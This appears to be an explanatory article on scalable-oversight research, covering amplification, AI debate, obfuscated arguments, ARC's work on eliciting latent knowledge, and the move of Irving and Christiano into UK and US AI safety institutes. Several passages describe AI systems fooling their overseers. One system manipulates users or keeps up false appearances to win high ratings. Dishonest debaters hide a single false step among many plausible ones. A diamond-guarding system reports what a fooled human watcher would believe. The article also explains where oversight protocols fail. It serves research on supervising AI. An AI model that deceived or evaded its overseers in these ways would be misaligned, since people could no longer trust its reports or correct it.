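# Debate and scalable-oversight theorists in government AI safety institutes

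## Supervising AI whose work people cannot check

Geoffrey Irving, a machine-learning researcher best known for a training method called debate, joined the UK AI Safety Institute as a research director in February 2024, according to the *Third progress report* by its chair, Ian Hogarth (2024). In April the US Commerce Secretary named Paul Christiano, who had developed debate with Irving, head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, a release from NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute.

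Both institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study how to make them safe. Christiano and Irving had both worked on what is now called scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from two papers that OpenAI researchers wrote in 2018. One proposed amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving the parts to AI assistants, and a model then learns to imitate the whole procedure. The other proposed debate, a training game in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge picks the winner. Christiano co-wrote both papers, and Irving co-wrote the one on debate.

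### Where human ratings stop working

Training a machine-learning system requires a training signal, which marks each output as better or worse. A short program can supply this signal for the board game Go by counting the score at the end. No such program exists for recognising a cat or driving a car well, so people supply the signal by labelling pictures, demonstrating the task, or saying which of two outputs they prefer. Developers can then fit a model to those preferences and train the system to produce outputs that the model scores highly, which is roughly how chatbots learn to be helpful. This method assumes that the people rating outputs can tell a good answer from a bad one.

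In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described some tasks as "beyond human scale" because nobody can do them alone or take in enough of what the system has seen to judge its work. Their examples include setting economic policy, managing the security of a large computer network and designing a city's transit system. Waiting for results is usually impractical, since a developer who wanted to train on the long-term health of real transit systems would get each new data point ten years late.

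If the developer keeps collecting ratings on work that raters cannot check, the ratings measure how good an answer looks. When a sound answer and a flawed one look alike to the rater, the rating doesn't help tell them apart. If the flawed one looks better, training pushes the system towards it, and a more capable system is better at finding such cases. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of user-reported satisfaction, which is a decent proxy for long-term benefit until a system maximises it. The system may then keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

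Even where experts could check the work, they may cost too much. The essay *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* takes an example from Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted state laws. Moses gave himself enormous power by putting a few key phrases in the bills, and the legislators who sponsored and passed them did not notice. Before anyone could trust a law drafted by a language model, knowledgeable lawyers would have to be paid to read every line, and their work would produce only one training example.

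### Amplification

A person who cannot answer a hard question may still know how to break it up, and may recognise how the pieces fit together once someone else has answered them. Amplification turns this into a training loop:

1. The person takes a question and writes a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of the model answers the subquestion. The person asks further subquestions, which can depend on the answers so far.
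3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains on the pair of original question and combined answer, so that it learns to give that answer directly.
5. The loop starts again with the improved model as the assistant.

For the transit system, the person might ask which of two designs is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and construction splits again into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. Combining the answers takes both facts and value judgements, such as which risks a city should accept. Christiano and colleagues hoped the model would learn those judgements along with the skill.

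At first the model answers at random. The person can still answer the easiest questions alone, and the model learns to copy those answers. With the model's help, the person can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones. In one of the paper's toy tasks, the model sees a fixed shuffle of 64 items and has to say where an item ends up after a given number of shuffles. The decomposition procedure can only look up a single shuffle and halve the problem. For 40 shuffles, it finds the position after 20, then the position 20 shuffles on from there. It can handle two or three shuffles without the model. Once the model has learned those, the procedure can use it to handle four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63.

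The finished model answers a question at once, without splitting it into subquestions. The tree of subquestions exists only in the training data. If all goes well, the model approximates a vast team of copies of the person. With five subquestions to each question and ten levels of splitting, the bottom level of the tree would contain 9,765,625 questions.

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five such tasks, including finding the shortest path through a network and evaluating a chain of variable assignments. The model learned them almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It also needed far less outside guidance. Amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposition procedure for each task, while training on true answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification needed so few calls because a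 second model learned to imitate the procedure and produced the rest of the data.

This is good evidence that the loop can train stably with no answer key. But a hard-coded algorithm did the splitting in every experiment, so the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, as the authors acknowledge. Their case for expecting that people can is an analogy with organisations, which often outperform their individual members. The team of person and assistants only has to do somewhat better than a single assistant, even if the collaboration is wasteful. However, mistakes travel upwards because an answer at one level depends on several correct answers at the level below. In the shuffling task, accuracy fell slightly with each added level.

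### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two agents see the same question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose the agent who said the most useful true thing. The judge may be a person or a model trained to predict what a person would decide.

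The payoff is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a side that wins the judge's verdict with probability *p* has an expected payoff of *p*, and its opponent has 1 − *p*. Irving and colleagues considered and rejected a gentler rule that would reward both agents when both seem honest. Nobody can define honesty in advance, so under that rule the agents could settle on lies that agree with each other. Under the zero-sum rule, each agent always gains by exposing the other.

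"AI safety via debate" uses a choice of holiday as its worked example. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, without anybody having listed every argument for and against each place. If Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because her opening answer has failed. A debater has to defend everything it says, because the opponent can win by refuting one part of it.

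The method depends on that asymmetry, which Irving and colleagues stated as the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They said that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question. If it holds, two agents trained by playing against copies of themselves should move towards honesty, because honest answers survive attack. The trained system can then answer questions without a debate or a judge, much as an amplified model answers without its tree.

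Irving and colleagues came upon debate while trying to understand amplification better. Both methods work down a tree of subquestions until they reach one a person can answer. In amplification, the person or a model imitating the person has to find the right subquestion, while in debate that falls to the opponent, who has every incentive to find the one that most damages the other side's argument. If the task is to choose the best of 1,024 destinations and the judge can compare any two, debate needs only two statements, in which Alice names a destination and Bob names a better one if it exists. An amplification tree that compares pairs has to be ten levels deep.

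### P, NP and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to study how far beyond the judge's own ability such a game could reach. UK AISI later built a research programme on the same approach. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of its research agenda, covers when oversight methods have desirable equilibria, when they are provably impossible and how large their errors can be.

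The theory measures how the work grows with the size of the problem, *n*. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough standard for what is feasible. When *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million steps, which a computer does in an instant. If the number of steps instead doubles each time *n* increases by one, a problem of the same size takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a number with 31 digits.

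P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some procedure can solve in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a given number is prime.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time, even if nobody knows a fast way to find the proof. An example is seating several hundred dinner guests at a fixed number of tables when some of them refuse to sit together. Finding a seating plan may take impractically long, but a plan can be checked quickly by looking for a forbidden pair at each table.

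PSPACE is the class of problems that a procedure can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer can reuse memory, so the procedure can run through all 2ⁿ possibilities while storing only the current one and a running tally. A typical problem in PSPACE is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. PSPACE contains NP, and NP contains P. Nearly all complexity theorists expect the three classes to be different, but nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE.

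To apply this to training, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time procedure called *H* and put no limit on the AI systems. They could then match training methods to classes of problems. In the table, *q* is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Help the judge gets | What the judge can settle | Class | Training scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
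| None | *H*(*q*) | P | Supervised learning |
| One adviser | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Two debaters, one statement each | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P, a class between NP and PSPACE | Two-round game |
| Two debaters, polynomially many statements | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) | PSPACE | Debate |

With one adviser, the AI system searches for an answer and the judge checks it. If the adviser proposes a seating plan, the judge can check it table by table, and need not trust the adviser because a bad plan would fail. But if the adviser offers no plan, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the adviser is hiding one. Questions about who wins a game are harder still, because a proof that White can force a win must include an answer to every line Black might try, which makes it far too long for anyone to read.

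A second debater removes the need to read it. By a standard textbook theorem, every problem in PSPACE can be written in the form of the table's last row: there is a move such that for every reply there is a further move, and so on, until a polynomial-time check accepts. Irving and colleagues treat each "there is" as Alice's turn and each "for every" as Bob's. Alice can win whatever Bob does if the statement is true, and Bob can win whatever Alice does if it is false. So if both play optimally, the winner of the debate gives the right answer, and the judge only has to run the final check.

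(A single adviser can also reach PSPACE if the judge may toss coins and put unpredictable questions to it. The proof depends on rewriting the judge's procedure as algebra, however, and nobody can do that to a person.)

A debate of 20 moves with two options at each move has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible transcripts, and the judge reads only one. If Alice is right, she has a winning strategy that sets her reply to whatever Bob does. Bob's ten moves can be combined in 1,024 ways, so her strategy covers 1,024 transcripts, all of which she wins. A lone adviser would have to show the judge all of them. In the debate, Bob picks the line he thinks is most dangerous to Alice, and if she wins that one, the judge can infer that she would have won the rest. A 40-move debate has about 1.1 trillion possible transcripts, but the judge still reads only one, which is twice as long as before.

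The 2018 paper uses counting primes to show how such a game can expose a lie. The numbers from 0 to 15 include six primes: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half, and since the true figures are four and two, at least one of hers must be false. She says four and three, and Bob challenges her count for the upper half. She now has to divide three primes between 8–11 and 12–15, which contain one each. She says one and two, and Bob challenges her count for 12–15. She then says there is one prime in 12–13, which is true, and one in 14–15, which is false. Bob challenges the false claim, so she has to name the prime, and she says 15. The judge only has to check that her counts add up and whether 15 is prime. For the 2ⁿ numbers that can be written with up to *n* binary digits, the game takes *n* such challenges.

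The same halving works for a long simulation. Alice states the result at the end and at the midpoint, and Bob says which half is wrong. The method fails when each step involves chance, because Alice could choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues left that case open.

The judge does not need to read even one whole transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), from the UK institute, Google DeepMind and two universities, counted how many bits of the problem and the debate the judge has to look at. A number proportional to the logarithm of *n* is enough for any question that debate can efficiently decide. Alice writes out the judge's own computation step by step, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation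 has 1,048,576 elementary steps, the judge reads 20 bits to see where Bob is pointing and three more to check the step. This makes the debate far longer, because Alice has to write down the whole computation.

### What the PSPACE result assumes

Irving and colleagues called all of this an analogy and did not expect any practical system to solve every problem in PSPACE. They concluded from it that, in theory at least, a weak judge need not be the bottleneck, and that the limits would then lie in the models and in people's ability to train them.

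Evan Hubinger extended the classification in a 2020 catalogue, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. Under his definition, a training proposal "accesses" a class if some polynomial-time strategy for the human makes the optimal model correct on every problem in it, even if the human cannot verify the answers. Irving and colleagues had placed amplification level with debate, at PSPACE, reasoning that recursion to polynomial depth and adversarial games of polynomial length both define that class. Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, placed amplification higher, in the class of problems solvable in exponential time. The results differ because Hubinger's proof lets the chain of subquestions grow exponentially long, as long as each question stays short. No training run could follow such a chain, so the ranking is a poor guide to which method to build.

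A reader of the catalogue turned this into a general objection. The reader argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, while the optimal players in these proofs do solve them (assuming that P and PSPACE differ). On this argument, nobody can build the optimal players, so a safety argument about only those players does not cover any system that people could train. Another commenter replied that knowing the behaviour at the optimum is still useful, just as engineers reasonably put more trust in a learning algorithm that has been proven to converge given unlimited data and computing power. The same commenter doubted the model of the human more than the model of the machine. A person can solve a tiny instance of a hard NP problem but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the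 size of a problem, not whether a person has the time and attention to solve a particular one.

The reply about convergence seems right within its limits, but debate had no such proof in 2018. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that self-play should converge to optimal play, and they described how it might cycle instead. Both agents could become honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one could start lying again and win for a while. In the 20-move game, a single mistake by the honest agent can let the liar win, and the judge could not tell from the transcript that this had happened.

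The judge in the theorem has limited time but never makes a mistake. Real judges favour conclusions they already believe, and they may lose the thread of a long exchange even if they can follow each step. Such errors do more harm in a debate than in an ordinary survey of answers, because a dishonest debater can steer towards the transcripts that the judge gets wrong. If the judge misjudges 1% of the transcripts in the 20-move game, the debater has about 10,500 to aim for. In the prime-counting game, a judge who believes that 15 is prime lets Alice's false total stand, however well Bob has played up to that point.

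The theorem also assumes that Bob has enough computing power to identify the false half of a range, which requires knowing how many primes each half holds. The best method that Irving and colleagues could cite for counting primes up to *n* binary digits takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps. For thousand-digit binary numbers that is 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, more than any computer will ever perform. A real debater on the honest side might be able to tell that its opponent's argument fails somewhere but not where, a difficulty that researchers later named the obfuscated argument.

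## From human debates to efficient protocols, 2018 to 2023

Researchers at OpenAI ran into that difficulty in the second half of 2019, when they tested debate with people. Irving led the company's Reflection team, one of four safety teams he listed in an April 2019 talk, *Safety at OpenAI*. He, Beth Barnes, Christiano and Long Ouyang were looking for rules that would let someone who knows little about a subject reliably get correct answers from experts.

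### Experts in place of machines

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explained the idea in *Writeup* with the example of a hired physicist. If a layperson pays the physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has an incentive to give lazy or wrong answers that the layperson won't catch. An AI system trained on lay ratings has the same incentive, so rules that keep human experts honest might also work for training AI systems. If no such rules exist for human experts, training AI systems to answer honestly will probably be hard too.

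Two people who understood the problem played the debaters. One honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means available. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the exchange and pick the right answer. The team wanted judges to succeed more than 90% of the time. A small improvement over an unaided judge would not have been enough, because the team wanted to see in practice the systematic advantage that honesty has in the theory.

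The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water, the air weighs almost nothing, and the melted ice fills the space that the cube took up below the surface. The team dropped a question about slinky springs because videos settled the answer but nobody could find a convincing explanation, which debate needs because it works by examining an explanation piece by piece.

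In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and crowd workers were meant to judge the transcripts. The workers rushed, but the debates still failed with smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each problem. The dishonest debater would ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or reply with another question, until the judge lost track of which objections still stood.

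### Closing the loopholes

The team then ran debates until a dishonest debater found a way to win. They worked out the trick and changed the rules to stop it.

| The dishonest debater's trick | The new rule |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering away from weak points | Both sides state a few short claims and object to each other's. One disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round, and the last round decides the debate |
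| Making claims that are each true but misleading together | A debater can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Using a phrase in two senses | A debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate |
| Returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | Choosing the next subject costs a small part of the chooser's score |
| Overstating certainty | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

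The ice problem shows how the third trick works. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the total displacement does not change because the air no longer takes up space. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would cause a spill, but the displacement does not increase. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which half of the argument was under attack. The honest debater often failed to explain the switch to a judge within a 250-character limit.

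The team's remedy was cross-examination. When the debaters are AIs, the system saves a copy of each one as it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air, and the copy doesn't know which half of the argument is in dispute. If it answers consistently, the opponent can attack whichever half that answer makes false. If its answers vary, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a human debater, so people had to approximate the rule by replaying the debate after an unexpected answer, or by bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part.

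Barnes and colleagues showed that cross-examination also extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class believed to be larger, in which the proof of a "yes" may be exponentially long. The halving game for long computations requires Alice to state the situation at the midpoint. If that situation is too large for the judge to read, she can describe it vaguely and change her story later. Questioning separate copies of her holds her to one version, even if nobody ever writes that version out in full.

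Barnes explained the penalty for choosing a subject in an interview with podcast host Daniel Filan (Filan, 2021). An honest debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is can take the penalty several times to steer towards it, and then gains back more than was lost. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument can keep taking the penalty but never reaches a mistake.

The last rule in the table deals with a flaw in counting wins. Suppose the right probability for a claim is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The claim turns out true 98 times in 100, and each time the overconfident figure looks slightly better. Under a logarithmic score, the overconfident debater gains about 0.02 points over the 98% answer each time the claim is true and loses about 5.3 points each time it is false. Over 100 debates that is roughly 2 points gained and 10.6 lost, so overstating the probability lowers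 the debater's total score.

### Arguments that nobody can fault

These rules did not stop another trick, which Barnes encountered while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, that faster-moving fluid has lower pressure, to argue that water would squirt farther from one pipe. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the mistake. Under the rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not find a flaw in it.

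In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the general problem in *Debate update* and called it the obfuscated argument. Such an argument has a large number of plausible steps, only a few of which are wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to code-breakers. It is the product of two large primes that nobody has publicly identified. Suppose Alice claims the number is prime and Bob says it is not.

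Bob can be certain that he is right without knowing either factor. If a number *N* above 2 is prime, then 2^(*N*−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *N*. For *N* = 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime. The calculation doesn't involve the factors 3 and 5. A computer can run a similar test on RSA-2048 almost instantly.

Alice then offers an argument of her own. The smaller of any two factors must lie below the square root of the number, so it is enough to rule out factors in that range. She picks a number *X* within it and makes two claims:

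1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
2. It has no prime factor between *X* and the square root.

If both claims were true, RSA-2048 would be prime, so Bob knows that one of them is false, but not which. If he could always tell, he could ask Alice to keep splitting the false half, and after about a thousand rounds he would have the factor. Finding the false claim is therefore as hard as factoring the number, which neither debater can do. In the prime-counting game, Bob always knew which half to challenge because the theorem assumed he had unlimited computing power.

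Here Bob can only guess which half contains the factor, with an even chance of being right each time. Alice then splits the half he picks. After 20 rounds she has divided the range into 1,048,576 intervals, and Bob has one chance in 1,048,576 of having landed on the one that contains the factor. If the judge could check Bob's interval, they would almost certainly find no factor in it, just as Alice said.

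The judge can't take Bob's word that Alice's argument contains a mistake he can't locate, because Alice can say the same about his proof that the primality test works. Nearly every step of the dishonest argument would pass a check, as would every step of the honest one. To tell them apart, the judge would have to check so many steps that the debaters might as well write out both arguments in full and have a trained model read them.

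Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice. Bob's proof is short, so Alice should be able to find any flaw in it, and Bob may be able to convince the judge that she could. They worried that a dishonest debater could build such arguments about ordinary subjects. The debater picks a relevant claim that is about 50% likely to be true, asserts it, asserts that it implies the desired answer, and defends both assertions in the same way.

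In logic, if *F* is the false answer and *A* is an unrelated claim, the two assertions are "*A*" and "if *A* then *F*". One of them must be false. If *A* is false, the first fails, and if *A* is true, the second fails because *F* is false. Another round splits these two assertions into four, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Ten rounds give 1,024 assertions, only one of them false. The debater needs only a supply of claims that the opponent can't settle, and doesn't have to rely on cryptography.

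The evidence that people can do this in practice is thin. Barnes and Christiano reported that they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and published examples for three, involving an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. But Barnes told Filan that they had not robustly shown this by experiment. They had written some of these arguments, reviewed them and concluded that someone with practice could probably produce them at will. This made her pessimistic about debate, but she did not think it should necessarily convince others.

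The honest arguments were awkward too. Barnes and Christiano laid out two of them as trees of claims, and each already had around 30 claims with less than half the tree filled in. At the bottom of the trees, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater, a requirement Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

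One reader suggested holding a second debate about whether an argument was of this suspicious kind. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but that an expert's reasons for suspicion might also be hard to defend in a debate. For example, a physicist may feel from experience that one approach to a problem will get messy and another will not, but be unable to break that feeling into steps.

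Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, debate can be trusted only for problems in MA, which is NP with a judge who may toss coins. Such a judge can already settle these problems with a single adviser, so adding a second debater doesn't extend what the judge can settle. Barnes and Christiano still trusted arguments small enough for debaters to find a single flaw by searching at random, and arguments that stay correct unless many steps are wrong. But they believed that many important decisions have neither kind of argument to support them. Amplification has the same problem, because a person may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer, and nobody can tell a good split from a bad one without working through the whole tree of subquestions.

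### Christiano's return to theory

Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021, about a month after the obfuscated-arguments post. He had joined in 2017 after a doctorate in learning theory and came to run its language model alignment team (interview with Filan, 2021). He told TIME that he left mainly to return to theoretical research, which he considered his natural strength. He had spent four years on experiments largely because experimental work on alignment (making AI systems behave as their creators intend) was underdeveloped and he could help it get started. Several of his collaborators were also leaving to found Anthropic, which gave him less reason to stay. He had also thought a little about policy, because he expected companies to need pressure from people outsiders wouldn't see as partisans of the laboratories.

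In April, *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (Christiano, 2021) introduced ARC, a nonprofit whose only member so far was Christiano. He wanted to build a small team to work on theory, and later to test the resulting methods and help AI companies adopt them. He thought there was a good chance of large improvements within a few years.

ARC's first major research problem, eliciting latent knowledge, was how to get a model to report what it knows when people can't check the report. Barnes described debate's purpose in nearly the same terms, as knowing everything the model knows. But she and Christiano had come to think that debate suits knowledge a model can justify step by step. It does much worse with a rule of thumb that the model uses because it worked on millions of training examples, since no debater can show the judge all those examples.

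ARC's standard example is an AI system that guards a diamond. A thief places a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the system's internal predictions reflect the theft while the people watching the screen see nothing wrong. Developers could train the system to answer questions about the diamond on cases where people know the truth, but two different ways of answering would do equally well in training. One gives the answer that matches the system's internal predictions, and the other gives the answer that a person watching the screen would believe. The two give different answers only when the person is fooled, which is when an honest report matters.

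ARC later worked on heuristic arguments, which estimate how a system will behave without proving it. For example, a researcher might assume that two parts of a calculation are unrelated, then revise the estimate if someone points out a connection. ARC hoped to explain a neural network's behaviour this way even when a full proof would be impractically long.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Irving kept working on debate but moved to DeepMind, where he led the Scalable Alignment Team, according to *Geoffrey Irving*, a profile by the AI safety nonprofit LawZero. He doesn't appear to have explained the move publicly. He had come to AI from computational physics and geometry, and had worked at Pixar, where he received a screen credit on *WALL•E*. Before joining OpenAI, he co-led a Google Brain project on proving theorems with neural networks.

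In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, all then at Google DeepMind, dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. They required debate to take little computation for both the honest debater and the judge, while still allowing the dishonest debater an unlimited number of steps.

They treated human judgement as an oracle, the theorists' term for a black box that answers a question in a single step. A query might ask whether a scientific study has an obvious flaw, and the oracle answers yes or no. This let them avoid having to explain how people reach such judgements. The debaters can also consult the oracle, which represents an AI system predicting what a person would say. Only the judge's queries require a real person, so the aim is to keep those to a minimum.

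The basic protocol has three steps:

1. Alice carries out the whole task and writes down every step, including her prediction of the human answer wherever the task calls for judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, using at most one human judgement. If the step is right, Alice wins, and if it is wrong, Bob wins.

If Alice is honest, every step is correct, and Bob has no error to point to, even if he spends 2¹⁰⁰ steps looking for one. If Alice is dishonest, she has to write a wrong step somewhere, and Bob can find it by doing the task himself and looking for the first place where his record differs from hers. The two records agree up to that point, so the judge can settle the dispute by checking that one step. Alice can't hide the mistake among many plausible steps, because Bob can check them all.

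For a task of *T* steps, the honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to *T* log *T*. If *T* is 1,048,576, that is about 21 million, ignoring a constant factor. The number of human judgements does not grow with *T*. In 2018 Irving and his co-authors had left open the empirical question of whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Within this model, the honest debater can always win in a modest number of steps.

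The developer would train both debaters by having them play this game against each other. After training, Alice and Bob still debate, but no person takes part, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. This differs from the 2018 plan, in which a trained system could answer without a debate.

### Chance and disagreement

People disagree, so a realistic oracle gives random answers. The 2018 theory left this case open. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras separated the prediction from the outcome so that Alice could not choose convenient outcomes. Alice first states the probability of a "yes", say 75%. She and Bob then each supply a number between 0 and 1, using copies that cannot coordinate. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is at most 0.75, the answer is "yes". As long as one of the two numbers is random, the result is too, and neither debater can control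 it.

Bob can stop the debate at any step and dispute the stated probability. In the paper's example, a researcher asks an AI system to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn and to leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice excludes a study and predicts that 75% of people would call it flawed. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to human raters. Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

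This protocol needs a further assumption, because small errors can add up. If Alice misstates each of a thousand probabilities by a tenth of a percentage point, each error is too small to notice, but together they could change the result. The paper therefore requires the task to be *K*-Lipschitz, which means that changing the oracle's probabilities by some small amount changes the probability of the final answer by less than *K* times that amount. The number of human judgements then grows with *K*².

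A task that fails if any one of a thousand judgements is wrong has a *K* of about 1,000, so the protocol would need some multiple of a million human judgements. Checking all thousand directly would take less work. The protocol saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps, so it suits tasks in which no small set of judgements decides the outcome. Barnes and Christiano had made a similar exception for arguments that still hold despite a few mistakes.

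Even a fixed number of judgements can be very large. With the constants printed in the protocol, a task with *K* = 1 would require about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step. Theorists rarely try to keep such constants small, and the authors used different ones when they checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. The theorem still shows that the amount of human judgement need not increase with the length of the task, though it doesn't show that anyone could afford the training run.

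### Where obfuscation survives

The protocols cover any task whose full written record people could check if they had unlimited patience. They also cover tasks where the AI system must find a solution itself, as long as it can write out an argument for the solution that people could check in the same way. In the caffeine example, the researcher could ask the question and leave Alice to devise a plan, justify it and carry it out. These problems correspond to NP and MA with human judgement added, which is about as far as Barnes and Christiano thought debate between limited players could be trusted. The 2023 result therefore makes debate practical within this narrower range, but does not restore its original reach.

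The model still makes two generous assumptions, that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately and that those judgements are right often enough for the task to come out correctly. It leaves open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

The larger gap concerns tasks that an AI system can do quickly but cannot explain briefly. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, which appeared in June 2024, works through this case. By then Irving had left DeepMind (in December 2023, according to his *Reflections on AISI*) and moved to the UK institute. Suppose a system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and justifying each step to a person takes another 1,000. A complete record for the judge would have a million steps. Alice would seem to need far fewer steps if she wrote down only her own 1,000, let Bob dispute one, and then expanded that one into 1,000 smaller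 steps. She would write 2,000 in all.

However, this brings the factoring problem back. Alice can divide the range of possible factors of a large number into 1,000 intervals and claim, for each one, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one claim is false but not which, so he has to expand all 1,000, which removes the gain in efficiency. The 2023 protocol avoids this only because Bob can check every step that Alice writes. If the steps include claims that neither debater can check, she can hide a lie among them.

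The same essay proposes a partial defence in which Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain the factors. If she can't say, he may continue the debate on his number instead of hers, and he will win because he knows the answer. This works for factoring because such numbers are easy to make but hard to factor. For some other problems, including some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, Bob can't make a convincing example with a known answer.

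A reader asked what would stop Alice from admitting that she did not know. The reply was that nobody had yet found a useful way to define when two problems are similar enough for her ignorance of one to count against her on the other. It added that a different protocol with better properties was coming soon, presumably the prover-estimator debate published in 2025.

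## The appointments in London and Washington, 2023 to 2024

When that essay appeared in June 2024, Irving worked for a UK government institute and Christiano for a US one. Both institutes' main purpose was to test the newest AI models. They date from the first week of November 2023, when the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

### Two institutes in one week

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that ministers had set up earlier that year inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the taskforce's first progress report (2023), its chair, Ian Hogarth, reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the department's Secretary of State. The department's ministers answered to Parliament for the team's work, and the Treasury controlled its spending under the usual rules. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023,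 the department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) made the team permanent under a new name and gave it three tasks: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing foundational research on AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. The institute would not regulate AI, certify systems as safe, or decide whether companies could release them. Ministers, who had put £100 million into the Taskforce, promised to continue its 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

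Ministers included foundational research because they thought evaluations might be unable to detect some risks. They wanted the institute to take up promising work that companies and universities were neglecting. The theory of debate fits that description well, but none of their examples resembled it. They suggested tools for finding bias in training data, studies of why evaluators underestimate what a system can do, and ways to reduce filter bubbles in personalised assistants. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, wrote in the foreword that the institute would move discussion on from "the speculative and philosophical".

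The US institute had a narrower brief. The Department of Commerce placed it inside NIST, so its director worked under the head of NIST and ultimately the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo (*At the Direction of President Biden*, U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023). The institute would help the department carry out the duties President Biden had given it in an executive order a few days earlier. It would help develop standards for testing AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide test environments for outside researchers. The announcement did not mention foundational research.

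### Irving's case for government

Hogarth announced Irving's appointment in February 2024, and Irving started work in April. Later that year, Irving explained in *Why I joined AISI* why he had left industry.

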